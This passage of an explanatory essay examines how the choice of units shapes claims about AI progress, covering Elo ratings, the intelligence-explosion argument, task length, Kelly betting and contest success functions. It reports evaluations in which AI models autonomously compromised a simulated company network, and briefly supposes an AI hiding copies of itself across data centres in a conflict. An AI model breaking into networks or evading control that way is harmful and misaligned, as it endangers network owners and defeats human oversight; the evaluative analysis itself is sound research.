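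Some readers objected that linear gains in Elo are really exponential gains in quality. In a reply on 8 January, Princeton CITP published Felten's concession that the mathematics allows this. Exponentiating every Elo rating gives another rating, which Felten called ExpElo. A convenient version is

s = 10^(Elo/400)

and player A's expected share of the points against player B is then s_A / (s_A + s_B). Elo predicts results from the difference between two ratings and ExpElo from their ratio, but they make the same prediction for every game. Fogelson and colleagues, who use the statisticians' name "Bradley-Terry strength", compare it to a lottery in which each player holds s tickets and one draw decides the winner.

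| Elo lead over a fixed opponent | ExpElo relative to that opponent | Expected score | Points lost per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 500 |
| 400 | 10 | 90.9% | 91 |
| 800 | 100 | 99.0% | 10 |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 |

A program that climbs this table at a steady rate makes linear progress in Elo, exponential progress in ExpElo, and less and less progress in its expected score. Felten accepted that exponentiating can always turn linear growth into exponential growth, and that taking logarithms reverses it. He argued that the question is which measure is most natural for the task, and he chose Elo because Arpad Elo proposed it long before this debate, chess officials adopted it, and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes that are each 200 points wide.

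This defence is weak, because Elo's customary use shows only that it is convenient for comparing human players. Anywhere on the scale, a player can expect about 76 per cent of the points against someone exactly one class below, which is a good reason to space the classes evenly. But ExpElo describes the same classes equally well, with each about 3.2 times as strong as the one below. Felten's inference also requires deciding how much a higher rating matters for designing machines, which chess officials never had to do. If the intelligence of a sequence of machines grows roughly as T log T on one scale, which is slightly faster than linearly, then on the exponential of that scale the same machines' intelligence grows roughly as T^T, which is faster than any ordinary exponential.

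Felten's chess data still support the narrower claim that marginal returns to computing power diminish, even on the objectors' scale. At 50 Elo points a year, the rate he gives, ExpElo strength rises by about a third annually, or 5,600-fold over 30 years. Computing power growing at 60 per cent a year rises more than a millionfold over the same period, so strength grows roughly as computing power to the power 0.6. Squaring the strengths would give a power of 1.2 and make returns increase, but few people would call that scale natural. On any scale of skill, doubling the odds of beating a fixed opponent (a gain of about 120 Elo points) took two and a half years of progress and about three times the computing power, along with better algorithms.

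One reader, Sami Liedes, argued that we can only put chess players in order, so any number for their skill is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably right for chess, but that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the error rate in recognising images. He may have conceded too much about chess, because we can also learn from game results how often one player beats another. But we can't learn from them whether moving from even odds to 10 to 1 takes the same gain in skill as moving from 10 to 1 to 100 to 1. Another reader similarly pointed out that a student who scores 75 per cent on a mathematics test is not necessarily 50 per cent better at mathematics than a classmate who scores 50 per cent.

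### The proportionality thesis

Arguments for an intelligence explosion depend on units as well. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a careful version of I. J. Good's argument:

1. People build a machine that is more intelligent than they are by some amount δ.
2. Each such machine can build a successor that is more intelligent again by at least δ.
3. After enough generations, the result is superintelligence, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

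Step 2 rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He first defines δ as a difference in intelligence. To meet the objection that many steps of δ need not add up to superintelligence, he suggests treating δ as a ratio, with superintelligence at, say, 100 times the human level.

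Suppose the machines score 100, 110, 121 and 133.1, so that each is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer. If we replace each score with its logarithm to base 10, the sequence becomes 2, 2.041, 2.083 and 2.124. The differences are equal, but the percentage gains shrink from 2.07 to 2.03 to 1.99 per cent, so the thesis holds for differences and fails for ratios. If we take logarithms again, the differences shrink too, and the thesis fails for both.

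A change of units can also turn diminishing returns into steady growth. Chalmers gives an example in which his proportionality thesis fails because each machine improves on the last by a smaller percentage, first 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on. Starting at 100, the scores would never get beyond about 121. But if we relabelled the machines 100, 110, 121, 133.1 and so on, every gain would be 10 per cent and the thesis would hold indefinitely. The 49th successor would score more than 100 times the original on the new scale, but only about 1.21 times the original on the old one. The relabelling works only if no possible machine scores above the limit on the old scale, because the new scores grow without bound as the old ones approach it, which leaves no number for such a machine.

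Chalmers accepts that if his argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore allows only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough. But those intuitions come from comparing people and animals, and it is hard to say whether a person is 10 times or 10,000 times as intelligent as a mouse. The formal version of his argument has the same difficulty. There he requires a measure to put systems in the right order, and mentions only as an option that degrees of the measure might correspond to degrees of the capacity. Yet he then compares systems by ratios.

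Chalmers also asks whether enough growth in a capacity that improves itself, such as programming, would push some other capacity we care about past any given level. The answer does not depend on the scale we use to measure the first capacity, provided that the numbers can still rise without limit. For questions of power, we can ask directly whether any machine in the series can do a particular thing, such as break into a well-defended computer network.

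### Sceptical uses of the same curves

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) disputes Chalmers's evidence for proportionality. Chalmers suggested that a relatively small advantage in design ability over the average human led Alan Turing to design a computer, while the average human designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that the difference in ability is not obviously small. This seems right, because without a scale of design ability we can't say whether the gap was small or large.

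Thorstad's own case uses evidence like Felten's. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear improvements in performance. He also observes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which many readers would find implausible.

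The transistor example is a good argument against using hardware to measure intelligence, but it does not provide an alternative measure. The same increase amounts to 25 doublings, and "25 steps more intelligent" is no better founded than "33 million times more intelligent". The survey has the same weakness as Felten's graph, since an Elo rating can rise linearly while the corresponding ExpElo rating rises exponentially. Thorstad invites defenders of the explosion to supply measures that consistently show exponential growth, and finds that nobody has offered a plausible one. Exponentiating an existing measure would meet this request too easily, so the disagreement is over what makes a measure plausible.

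He is more persuasive when he asks anyone who claims a huge rise in intelligence to say what it would allow a machine to do. The same demand applies to sceptics, because even if a rating has risen only linearly, we still need to know what each extra point allows a machine to do.

Since Thorstad wrote, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, has introduced a measure that does grow exponentially. This measure, called the "time horizon", is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task would take a human. In METR's early data on software tasks, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Hours are on a ratio scale, and the length of work someone can complete is easier to connect to practical results than a chess rating. But this measure is also sensitive to the choice of unit, in this case the unit used for the outcome.

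### From accuracy per step to length of task

Felten offered the error rate as a natural measure, but even an error rate allows two readings. If errors fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, accuracy has risen by less than one percentage point, while errors have become ten times rarer. The difference matters when any mistake ruins the whole task, as in the earlier example of a plan carried out in stages. If a system gets each of n steps right with probability p, its chance of success is pⁿ, so the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

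n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Each row adds a tenth as much accuracy as the one before, but multiplies the task length by about ten. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, while length has no upper limit. Both columns of lengths describe the same systems, but the lengths differ by a factor of 69 depending on the reliability required.

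Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests made of short questions can make AI progress look slower than it is. If the longest task a system can complete half the time starts at one step and doubles four times, the system's accuracy per step rises from 50 per cent to 71, 84, 92 and then 96 per cent. The gains shrink from 21 points to 13, 8 and 4, so steady exponential growth in task length looks like a plateau in accuracy.

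They also tested how long language models could go without making a mistake. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the researchers supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. They tested seven models of different sizes from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and all except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models generally went much longer without a mistake, but each family included at most four sizes, too few to establish a precise law relating model size to the number of turns.

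These results do not fit the formula exactly. A model with constant accuracy would fail this soon only if it got about 95 per cent of steps right, but most of these models started close to 100 per cent and became less accurate as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues found one cause by planting errors in the record of a model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more mistakes the model made later. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness.

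The researchers then gave leading models of 2025 many words at once to find the most that each could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula held, these lengths would correspond to accuracies of about 99.99, 99.95 and 99.81 per cent per step. The longest length is about 18 times the shortest, but the accuracies would differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. Adding up numbers is much simpler than real work, where an agent can choose between many actions and may be able to correct its mistakes. The experiment shows that tiny differences in accuracy can matter a great deal, but it does not measure how much they matter in a business or a war.

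METR's data come closer to real work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple model explained them well. An AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, so its success rate halves with every fixed increase in length. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew this model after a new analysis of the data. The chance of failure per minute seems to fall with time:

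success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, λ sets the overall scale, and k is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it declines. The AI agents had a k of about 0.6, and humans about 0.37. If an agent completes ten-hour tasks half the time and its failure rate is constant, it can complete tasks of about nine minutes with 99 per cent reliability. With k at 0.6, that length falls to about half a minute. Ord notes that another curve fits the data slightly better and puts the 99 per cent length about 20 times higher, so it is unclear how long a task these agents can complete with high reliability.

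The falling failure rate may be misleading. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the same curve can arise when no task gets easier as it goes on. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent fails 1 per cent of the steps in easy tasks and 10 per cent in hard ones. The average failure rate on the first step is 5.5 per cent. After 20 steps, the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks, so the average rate among the tasks still running is about 2.2 per cent, although the rate within each task has not changed.

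Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. In four experiments on two open-weight models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the early steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. The rise from 69 steps to 693 is therefore best read as an idealized calculation. Real gains in task length could be smaller if long tasks make each step harder, or larger if the agent learns to catch its mistakes.

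Task length can have no ceiling and still take a great deal of computation to increase. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's errors takes about 90 times as much training computation, according to standard estimates. Since task length is roughly proportional to one divided by the error rate, doubling it would also take about 90 times as much, and a tenfold increase about three million times as much. If more computation alone had produced the doubling every seven months that METR found, training computation would have had to grow more than 2,000-fold a year. It grew far more slowly, so much of the progress must have come from better algorithms and training methods. An investor who buys only more computing could face steeply diminishing returns in task length as well as in accuracy.

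Which outcome to measure depends on what the user needs. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks an AI's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so improving a model that is already right 99.9 per cent of the time would help little. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project, and benefits from every further reduction in errors. A government that consults an AI about one election is like the first engineer. A group planning a secret operation with hundreds of steps, any of which could expose it, is more like the second.

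The choice of units also affects how long a lead lasts. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer whose spending on computing grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed but who benefits from cheaper chips and better algorithms. They prove that the gap between them eventually closes on any measure with a ceiling. On measures without one, it closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. Budget smartphones can now beat world chess champions, so heavy spending no longer noticeably improves the chance of beating a human at chess. Task length has no ceiling, and the richer developer's lead on that measure could keep growing. Even where the gap eventually closes, it usually widens first, and a temporary lead could be enough to win a war.

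### What survives a change of input units

According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), Stevens concluded from his classification that we should use only statistics that stay the same under every legitimate way of assigning the numbers. If our scale of intelligence may be only ordinal, this rule excludes marginal and average returns, since both divide a gain by units of intelligence. We can still use the total return between two particular agents. Replacing the delivery firm's worst planner with its best adds 70 parcels a day, whatever scores we give them.

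Relabelling the agents also preserves their order and any ceiling on the outcome. If no planner could deliver more than 180 parcels with the same vans and drivers, that limit would hold whatever labels we gave the planners. Measuring a different outcome might add or remove a ceiling, since accuracy cannot exceed 100% but task length has no upper limit. We therefore have to decide which outcome to measure before asking how much room for improvement is left.

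The chance that one agent beats a particular opponent is also unaffected, because it is a probability. Felten and his critics could disagree about whether chess programs had improved linearly or exponentially, but not about how often a program rated 400 points higher should win. Changing the units also doesn't affect the resources needed to offset an advantage. The best humans need a handicap of about 2.4 pawns against today's engines whether we rate the players in Elo or ExpElo.

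These quantities describe particular agents, so we cannot use them alone to predict what a machine far beyond any existing one would achieve. That requires a curve with defined units. Computing power and money are safer units than IQ because everyone agrees on what it means to double them.

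## Winning against an opponent versus doing well in absolute terms

The same gain in intelligence can greatly improve what an agent achieves alone but barely affect its chances against a rival, or the reverse, so the two need separate measures. The absolute payoff is what an agent achieves, measured without reference to a rival. The win probability is the chance that the agent beats a given opponent in a given contest.

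Suppose an agent's intelligence rises from x to x′. Its absolute gain is A(x′) − A(x), where A is the absolute payoff. Its gain against a rival of intelligence y is W(x′, y) − W(x, y), where W is the win probability. A alone does not determine W, because W also depends on the rival and on the rules of the contest. Four cases show how much the two gains can differ.

| Case | Improvement | Absolute gain | Gain against rivals |
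|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | A careful adult becomes a perfect player | Almost none | Almost none |
| Chess | A player goes from 92 sound moves in 100 to 100 | 8 more sound moves in 100 | From even chances to winning about 98% of games |
| Medical research | A team becomes able to cure a common disease | Very large | None, as there is no opponent |
| A market where all traders improve equally | Every trader's forecast moves from 55% to the true 60% | More accurate forecasts | None |

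In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), where even a careful child can draw with any opponent, neither measure has room to rise.

The chess figures follow Felten in assuming that a game lasts 50 moves and that any unsound move loses to a perfect opponent. A player who finds 92 sound moves in 100 gets through only 1.5 per cent of games without a mistake, so the perfect opponent is nearly certain to win. If the same two players solved separate chess puzzles for a dollar per puzzle, the same difference in skill would earn the perfect player $100 for every $92 the other earned, or about 9 per cent more.

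An antibiotic that saves 100,000 people a year saves them whether or not another laboratory was about to discover it. Bacteria evolve resistance, but they can't anticipate what researchers will do and plan around it. Two companies racing to patent the drug compete only for the revenue.

Traders in a prediction market who all think an event has a 55 per cent chance of happening have no reason to bet against each other. If they all move to a more accurate estimate of 60 per cent, they still have no reason to bet, so no trader gains on another, but anyone who consults the market price gets a better forecast. An improvement can also raise both absolute and relative performance, as when a firm finds a much cheaper way to make steel and takes its rivals' customers.

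An AI that is only slightly more accurate than people might therefore still beat them, and one that can cure diseases might not.

### A one per cent difference over 1,000 bets

Ada and Ben bet against each other on a long series of events, each with a 60 per cent chance of happening. Throughout the series, Ada believes the chance is 60 per cent and Ben believes it is 55 per cent.

Ada and Ben are hard to tell apart on most measures of forecasting. Both think each event more likely than not, so they would give the same answer to every yes-or-no question. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests language models on 3,000 Polymarket questions, uses the Brier score partly because it separates forecasters who agree on the answer but differ in confidence. Ada's expected Brier score is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.2400. Ben's is higher by the square of his error, 0.05² = 0.0025, so his score is 0.2425,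 about 1 per cent above Ada's.

They start with $100 each. Before every event, each puts all their money into a common pot, split between Yes and No according to their beliefs. They then share the pot in proportion to how much each bet on the actual outcome.

| First bet | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Stake on Yes | $60 | $55 |
| Stake on No | $40 | $45 |
| Wealth if the event happens | $104.35 | $95.65 |
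| Wealth if it does not | $94.12 | $105.88 |

Backing both sides is a way of holding money back, because the stakes partly cancel. In effect, Ada risks $5.88 to win $4.35.

This way of betting comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), in which the Bell Labs engineer John Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries baseball results before other people hear them, so that the gambler can still bet at even odds. If the wire is always right, the gambler should stake everything and will double the money each time. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, staking everything gives the highest average winnings, but doing so repeatedly will almost surely leave the gambler broke. Money grows fastest in the long run, by about 2 per cent per bet, if the gambler stakes a fifth of it each time. Kelly proved that, when the organiser takes no cut, the best policy is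 to divide one's capital among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, whatever the odds.

To see how Ada gains on Ben, we can follow the ratio of her wealth to his. Each time an event happens, the ratio is multiplied by 0.60/0.55, or 1.091. Each time one fails to happen, it is multiplied by 0.40/0.45, or 0.889. The size of the pot and the odds affect both bettors alike, so they cancel out. In 1,000 bets about 600 events happen, and the ratio becomes

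(0.60/0.55)⁶⁰⁰ × (0.40/0.45)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 163

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives the average gain per bet:

0.6 × ln(0.60/0.55) + 0.4 × ln(0.40/0.45) = 0.0522 − 0.0471 = 0.0051

This quantity is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to Ben's belief, a measure of how far a belief p is from the true probability q:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

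D(q, belief) is zero when the belief is correct, as Ada's is. The logarithm of the ratio of Ada's wealth to Ben's rises by an average of D(q, Ben's belief) − D(q, Ada's belief) per bet. Over 1,000 bets the rise averages 5.09 in total, which corresponds to multiplying the wealth ratio by about 163 (e^5.09).

*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) applies the same calculation to whole markets. It shows that when traders are equally patient and bet in this way, the one whose beliefs have the lowest relative entropy eventually holds almost all the wealth. That trader's beliefs can be wrong, as long as they are less wrong than everyone else's. If two traders hold identical beliefs, the expression is zero and their shares stay the same, as in the market where everyone improves equally.

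Most of this result can be worked out from the Brier scores. When beliefs are close to the truth, relative entropy is approximately (p − q)² / (2q(1 − q)), so Ada gains on Ben at about half the percentage difference between their scores. This gain is only half of 1 per cent per bet, but it compounds. *Foresight Arena* calls the margin over a busy prediction market intrinsically small, yet that margin starts at 0.01, four times the difference between Ada and Ben. A rival who believed 50 per cent would trail Ada by 0.01, and she would typically reach the same 163-to-1 lead after about 250 bets.

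Luck also plays a part, especially early on.

| Number of bets | Typical ratio of Ada's wealth to Ben's | Chance that Ada is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 70% |
| 500 | 13 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 163 | 94% |
| 2,000 | 27,000 | 99% |

The typical ratio is the one Ada should expect on the logarithmic scale, and she has about an even chance of doing better or worse than it. After 1,000 bets, the ordinary average ratio is about 23,000, because a few very lucky runs produce enormous ratios. In about two thirds of runs, the ratio is between 7 and 3,900.

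When Ada has 163 times as much money as Ben, she has $198.78 and he has $1.22, so she has not quite doubled her money. She can never do better than double it, because there is only $200 in the pot. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves more generally that no trader's wealth can exceed the total that everyone brought to the market. Ada would become rich only if somebody kept supplying new money. If a bookmaker with unlimited funds kept offering odds based on Ben's belief, her wealth would typically grow 163-fold.

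### When better forecasts fail to compound

Ada's lead depends on making many independent bets. If she and Ben spread their money over 1,000 contracts that all depended on the same election, they would in effect be making a single bet, and she would finish either 9 per cent ahead or 11 per cent behind. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 bettors with different beliefs about an event that had a 50 per cent chance of happening in each round. Fifteen rounds were too few to separate accuracy from luck. In one run, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and the richest bettors were those who believed the chance was about two thirds.

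For Ada's lead to keep growing, Ben also has to keep betting. After about 216 bets, he has typically lost half his money, and if he stops there, her lead stays at 3 to 1. He could also learn from the results, since several hundred events would give him good evidence that the true chance was nearer 60 per cent than 55.

Ben can also protect himself by giving weight to the market price. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking half the amount given by Kelly's rule is equivalent to holding a belief midway between one's own and the price. Once Ada owns most of the money, the price is close to 60 per cent, so by staking half, Ben would bet as if he believed the probability was 57.5 per cent. His error would be half as large and he would fall behind about a quarter as fast. At that rate, 1,000 bets would produce a ratio of 3.6. If he simply copied the price, he would lose nothing. *The wisdom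 of the crowd in dynamic economies* similarly models a whole market in which some traders partly follow the consensus. It aims to explain how traders with opposite biases can both survive, so that their errors keep cancelling out.

Even a small fee can prevent a trade. Suppose the organiser keeps 5 per cent of every payout, so that a winning $1 ticket pays 95 cents. Ada will pay no more than 57 cents for a Yes ticket. Ben will take the other side only if Yes costs at least 57.25 cents. No price suits both, so they do not trade, and Ada's better forecasts earn her nothing.

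Compounding also requires the winner to reinvest. Kelly describes a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest his winnings. If Ada placed 1,000 one-dollar bets at the opening price of 57.5 cents, her expected profit would be about $43, and it would grow linearly with the number of bets. Spending also reduces what a trader can reinvest, and Blume and Easley combine it with accuracy in a "survival index". In this example, the index is the logarithm of the share of wealth a trader keeps between bets, minus the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs. If Ada spent 1 per cent of her wealth after each bet and Ben spent nothing, Ben would typically hold 142 times her wealth after 1,000 bets, despite his worse forecasts.

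Depending on how people bet, a less accurate forecaster can even earn more than a more accurate one. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives an example in which an event has a 60 per cent chance and the market price is 50 cents. One forecaster says 45 per cent and another says 90 per cent. The first is closer to the truth and has the better Brier score, but bets against the event and loses an average of 20 cents per dollar staked. The overconfident forecaster bets on the event and gains an average of 20 cents per dollar. This advantage depends on fixed stakes. If both kept betting at that price and used Kelly's rule to set each stake as a share of their current funds, both would lose money in the long run, and the overconfident one would lose it more than ten times as fast.

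Real markets also don't let people trade on every possible event. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves that in markets that do, called complete markets, wealth moves towards traders with accurate beliefs, provided that the traders are otherwise alike. In incomplete markets this result can fail, and traders' preferences can affect who survives. Borrowing limits and transaction costs also restrict trade. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to judge whether such restrictions leave people better off when their beliefs differ.

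Financial trading comes closest to meeting all these conditions, so a tiny advantage in prediction can be worth a lot there. A government at war makes a few large, connected decisions and cannot repeat the war 1,000 times. Slightly better forecasts may still help it win, but the betting example is not evidence that they would give it a lead of 163 to 1.

### Work without an opponent

Most tests of AI measure absolute performance. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is among the closest to real work. Its 240 projects, most of them collected from freelancers who had already done the work for pay, include architecture, video games, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

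An AI agent receives the client's brief and any accompanying files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the human's. In October 2025 the best agent achieved 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports rates of 41.3 per cent for the model of that name, 21.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

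The professional freelancer's work is a fixed standard in this test, because the freelancer finished the job before the AI began and cannot respond to what the AI does. The AI's success also takes nothing away from the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that required dealing with other people, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Search ranking is a contest, since one site can rise only if another falls.

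The same data can produce a relative score. Mazeika and colleagues calculate Elo ratings for AI agents by asking evaluators which of two agents' work is better, and they set the human standard at 1,000. If we count ties as wins, an automation rate of 2.5 per cent corresponds to a rating about 636 points below the human standard, and 41.3 per cent to one about 61 points below. Unlike opponents in a chess match, the agents never interact, so the rating compares work that each produced separately.

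Even when models do not interact, absolute and relative scores can give different impressions of them. Anthropic lists two results for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work: the percentage of a marking scheme that each model satisfied, and an Elo rating. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied almost the same share of the scheme, 61.5 and 61.2 per cent, but their Elo ratings were 1669 and 1800. By the usual formula, evaluators should prefer the work of Opus 5.5 about 68 per cent of the time. The marking scheme may omit qualities that evaluators notice when they compare two pieces of work.

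### A network with nobody defending it

Breaking into a computer network looks more like a contest, because the network's owners want to keep intruders out. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports a test of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and the institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, at $429.

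Succeeding 12 times out of 12 does not show that a model's win probability is close to 100 per cent. The sample is small, and a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing the same result. The more serious problem is that there was no opponent. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated controls but no security team watching for intruders and responding to them. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The people who built the network made all their decisions before the attack began, so the models faced a very hard problem that stayed the same while they worked on it.

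A defender who responds could change the result a great deal. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and a model can always complete each one, so it succeeds every time on an undefended network. If a security team has a 1 per cent chance of noticing and expelling the intruder at each step, the attack succeeds 72 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent it succeeds 19 per cent of the time, and at 10 per cent only 3 per cent.

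The test could also understate the models' abilities. They had no security team to hide from, so the test does not show how stealthy they could be if they tried. Thesis9 reports that the institute considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. Real networks are usually larger and have human users, which gives an attacker more ways in but also more to search.

The AI Security Institute had acknowledged the same gap in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests in which Anthropic's model faced no active defenders and was not penalized for setting off alerts, and concludes that the tests could not establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The institute planned to build test networks with active monitoring and real-time response. Tests on these networks would give a probability of winning, but only against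 the defenders who took part, with the staff, tools and time they had.

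## How an advantage turns into a chance of winning

Predicting a contest requires a contest success function, economists' term for a rule that converts each side's strength into its chance of winning. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) compares it to a production function, which relates a factory's inputs to its output. Unlike a factory's inputs, which work together, the inputs to a contest work against each other, so a side's chance of winning rises with its own effort and falls with its rival's. Economists use these functions to study lobbying, lawsuits, elections, patent races, sport and war.

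### The ratio form

The economist Gordon Tullock used the best-known version in 1980 to study firms that spend money lobbying for government favours. If the two sides commit resources C₁ and C₂, the first side wins with probability

p = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

This is called the ratio form because the odds, (C₁/C₂)^m, depend only on the ratio of the two sides' resources. The exponent m, called the steepness, sets how sharply a lead raises the chance of winning. When m is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which every dollar buys one ticket.

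| Lead in resources | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 89% |
| 10 to 1 | 76% | 91% | 99.9% |

When m is close to zero, resources hardly matter and the contest is nearly a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win, as it is in Lanchester's laws of combat.

Steepness also determines whether returns rise or fall. If m is 1 or less, each extra unit of resources adds less to a side's chance of winning than the one before. If m is greater than 1, returns increase at first and start to diminish once the side's chance reaches (m − 1)/(2m). With m = 3 and a rival who commits 100 units, returns start to diminish when the side has about 79 units, which gives it a one-in-three chance. Going from 20 to 40 units adds 5 percentage points to its chance, from 60 to 80 adds 16, and from 120 to 140 adds 10.

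Economists sometimes read p as a share of the prize instead of a chance of winning all of it. An actor either has a decisive strategic advantage or lacks one, so only the chance reading makes sense here. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses the ratio form this way, with the winner getting both sides' resources and the loser getting nothing.

### The difference form

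Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objected that the ratio form has two implausible consequences. A side that commits nothing must lose everything, however little its rival commits. Peace is also impossible, because if neither side spends anything and they split the prize, either of them could take all of it by spending a penny. In reality, countries do live in peace, and some surrender without losing everything, partly because it costs the victor effort to find and carry off the spoils. Hirshleifer therefore proposed a formula that uses the difference between the two sides' resources:

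p = 1 / (1 + exp(k(C₂ − C₁)))

Here k is the steepness. If k is 0.04, a side with 150 units has an 88 per cent chance against a rival with 100, and a side with 1,050 units has the same chance against a rival with 1,000. The ratio form with m = 1 gives 60 per cent in the first case and 51 per cent in the second. With k at 0.04, a side that commits nothing against 100 units still has a chance of about 2 per cent.

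Peace is possible under this formula. Suppose k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100 to each side. If neither side is fighting, one unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by at most one percentage point. That gain is worth no more than the unit of effort, so neither side has a reason to start. If the prize is instead worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the first side commits about 66 units and the second does best to commit nothing. The second side still keeps a 6.7 per cent chance, or share, of the prize.

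In the difference form, returns increase until the two sides are equal and diminish after that. Hirshleifer thought this matched military experience, in which an army gains most by going from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger. He cited Trevor Dupuy's study of battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, where the turning point was near equal strength, but not exactly at it. Dupuy attributed the gap to the greater effectiveness of German units.

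Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information and weapons never lose their effectiveness. He expected the difference form to suit conflicts in which the losers have places to hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. Ewerhart has since applied a difference form to insurgency. An AI that could hide copies of itself in many data centres would have such places, and so would people who could live without computer networks.

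The ratio form can still be used when there are refuges. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2026) analyses a version that adds a fixed head start to each side's strength, so that a side has some chance of winning even if it makes no effort.

### One formula on two scales

The difference form becomes the ratio form when we measure inputs in logarithms. If C₁ and C₂ are the logarithms of resources R₁ and R₂, then

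exp(k(ln R₂ − ln R₁)) = (R₂/R₁)^k

and the chance of winning is R₁^k / (R₁^k + R₂^k), which is the ratio form with m = k. Elo and ExpElo ratings are one such pair, with k = (ln 10)/400, or about 0.0058, for Elo and m = 1 for ExpElo.

Hirshleifer's argument about the turning point therefore depends partly on units. If we plot the ratio form against the logarithm of resources, its returns also switch from increasing to decreasing where the two sides' resources are equal, whatever m is. His argument about refuges does not depend on units, because it concerns a side that has committed nothing.

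In 1996 the economist Stergios Skaperdas worked out which assumptions lead to each form. Rai and Sarin (2007), in *Generalized Contest Success Functions*, restate his axioms, which in plain words are:

- The contestants' chances add up to 100 per cent.
- A contestant who puts in more effort has a higher chance.
- Two contestants who put in the same effort have the same chance.
- If we learn that the winner belongs to a smaller group, the chances of the people in that group stay in the same proportion to one another.
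- The result of a contest within a smaller group does not depend on how much effort outsiders make.

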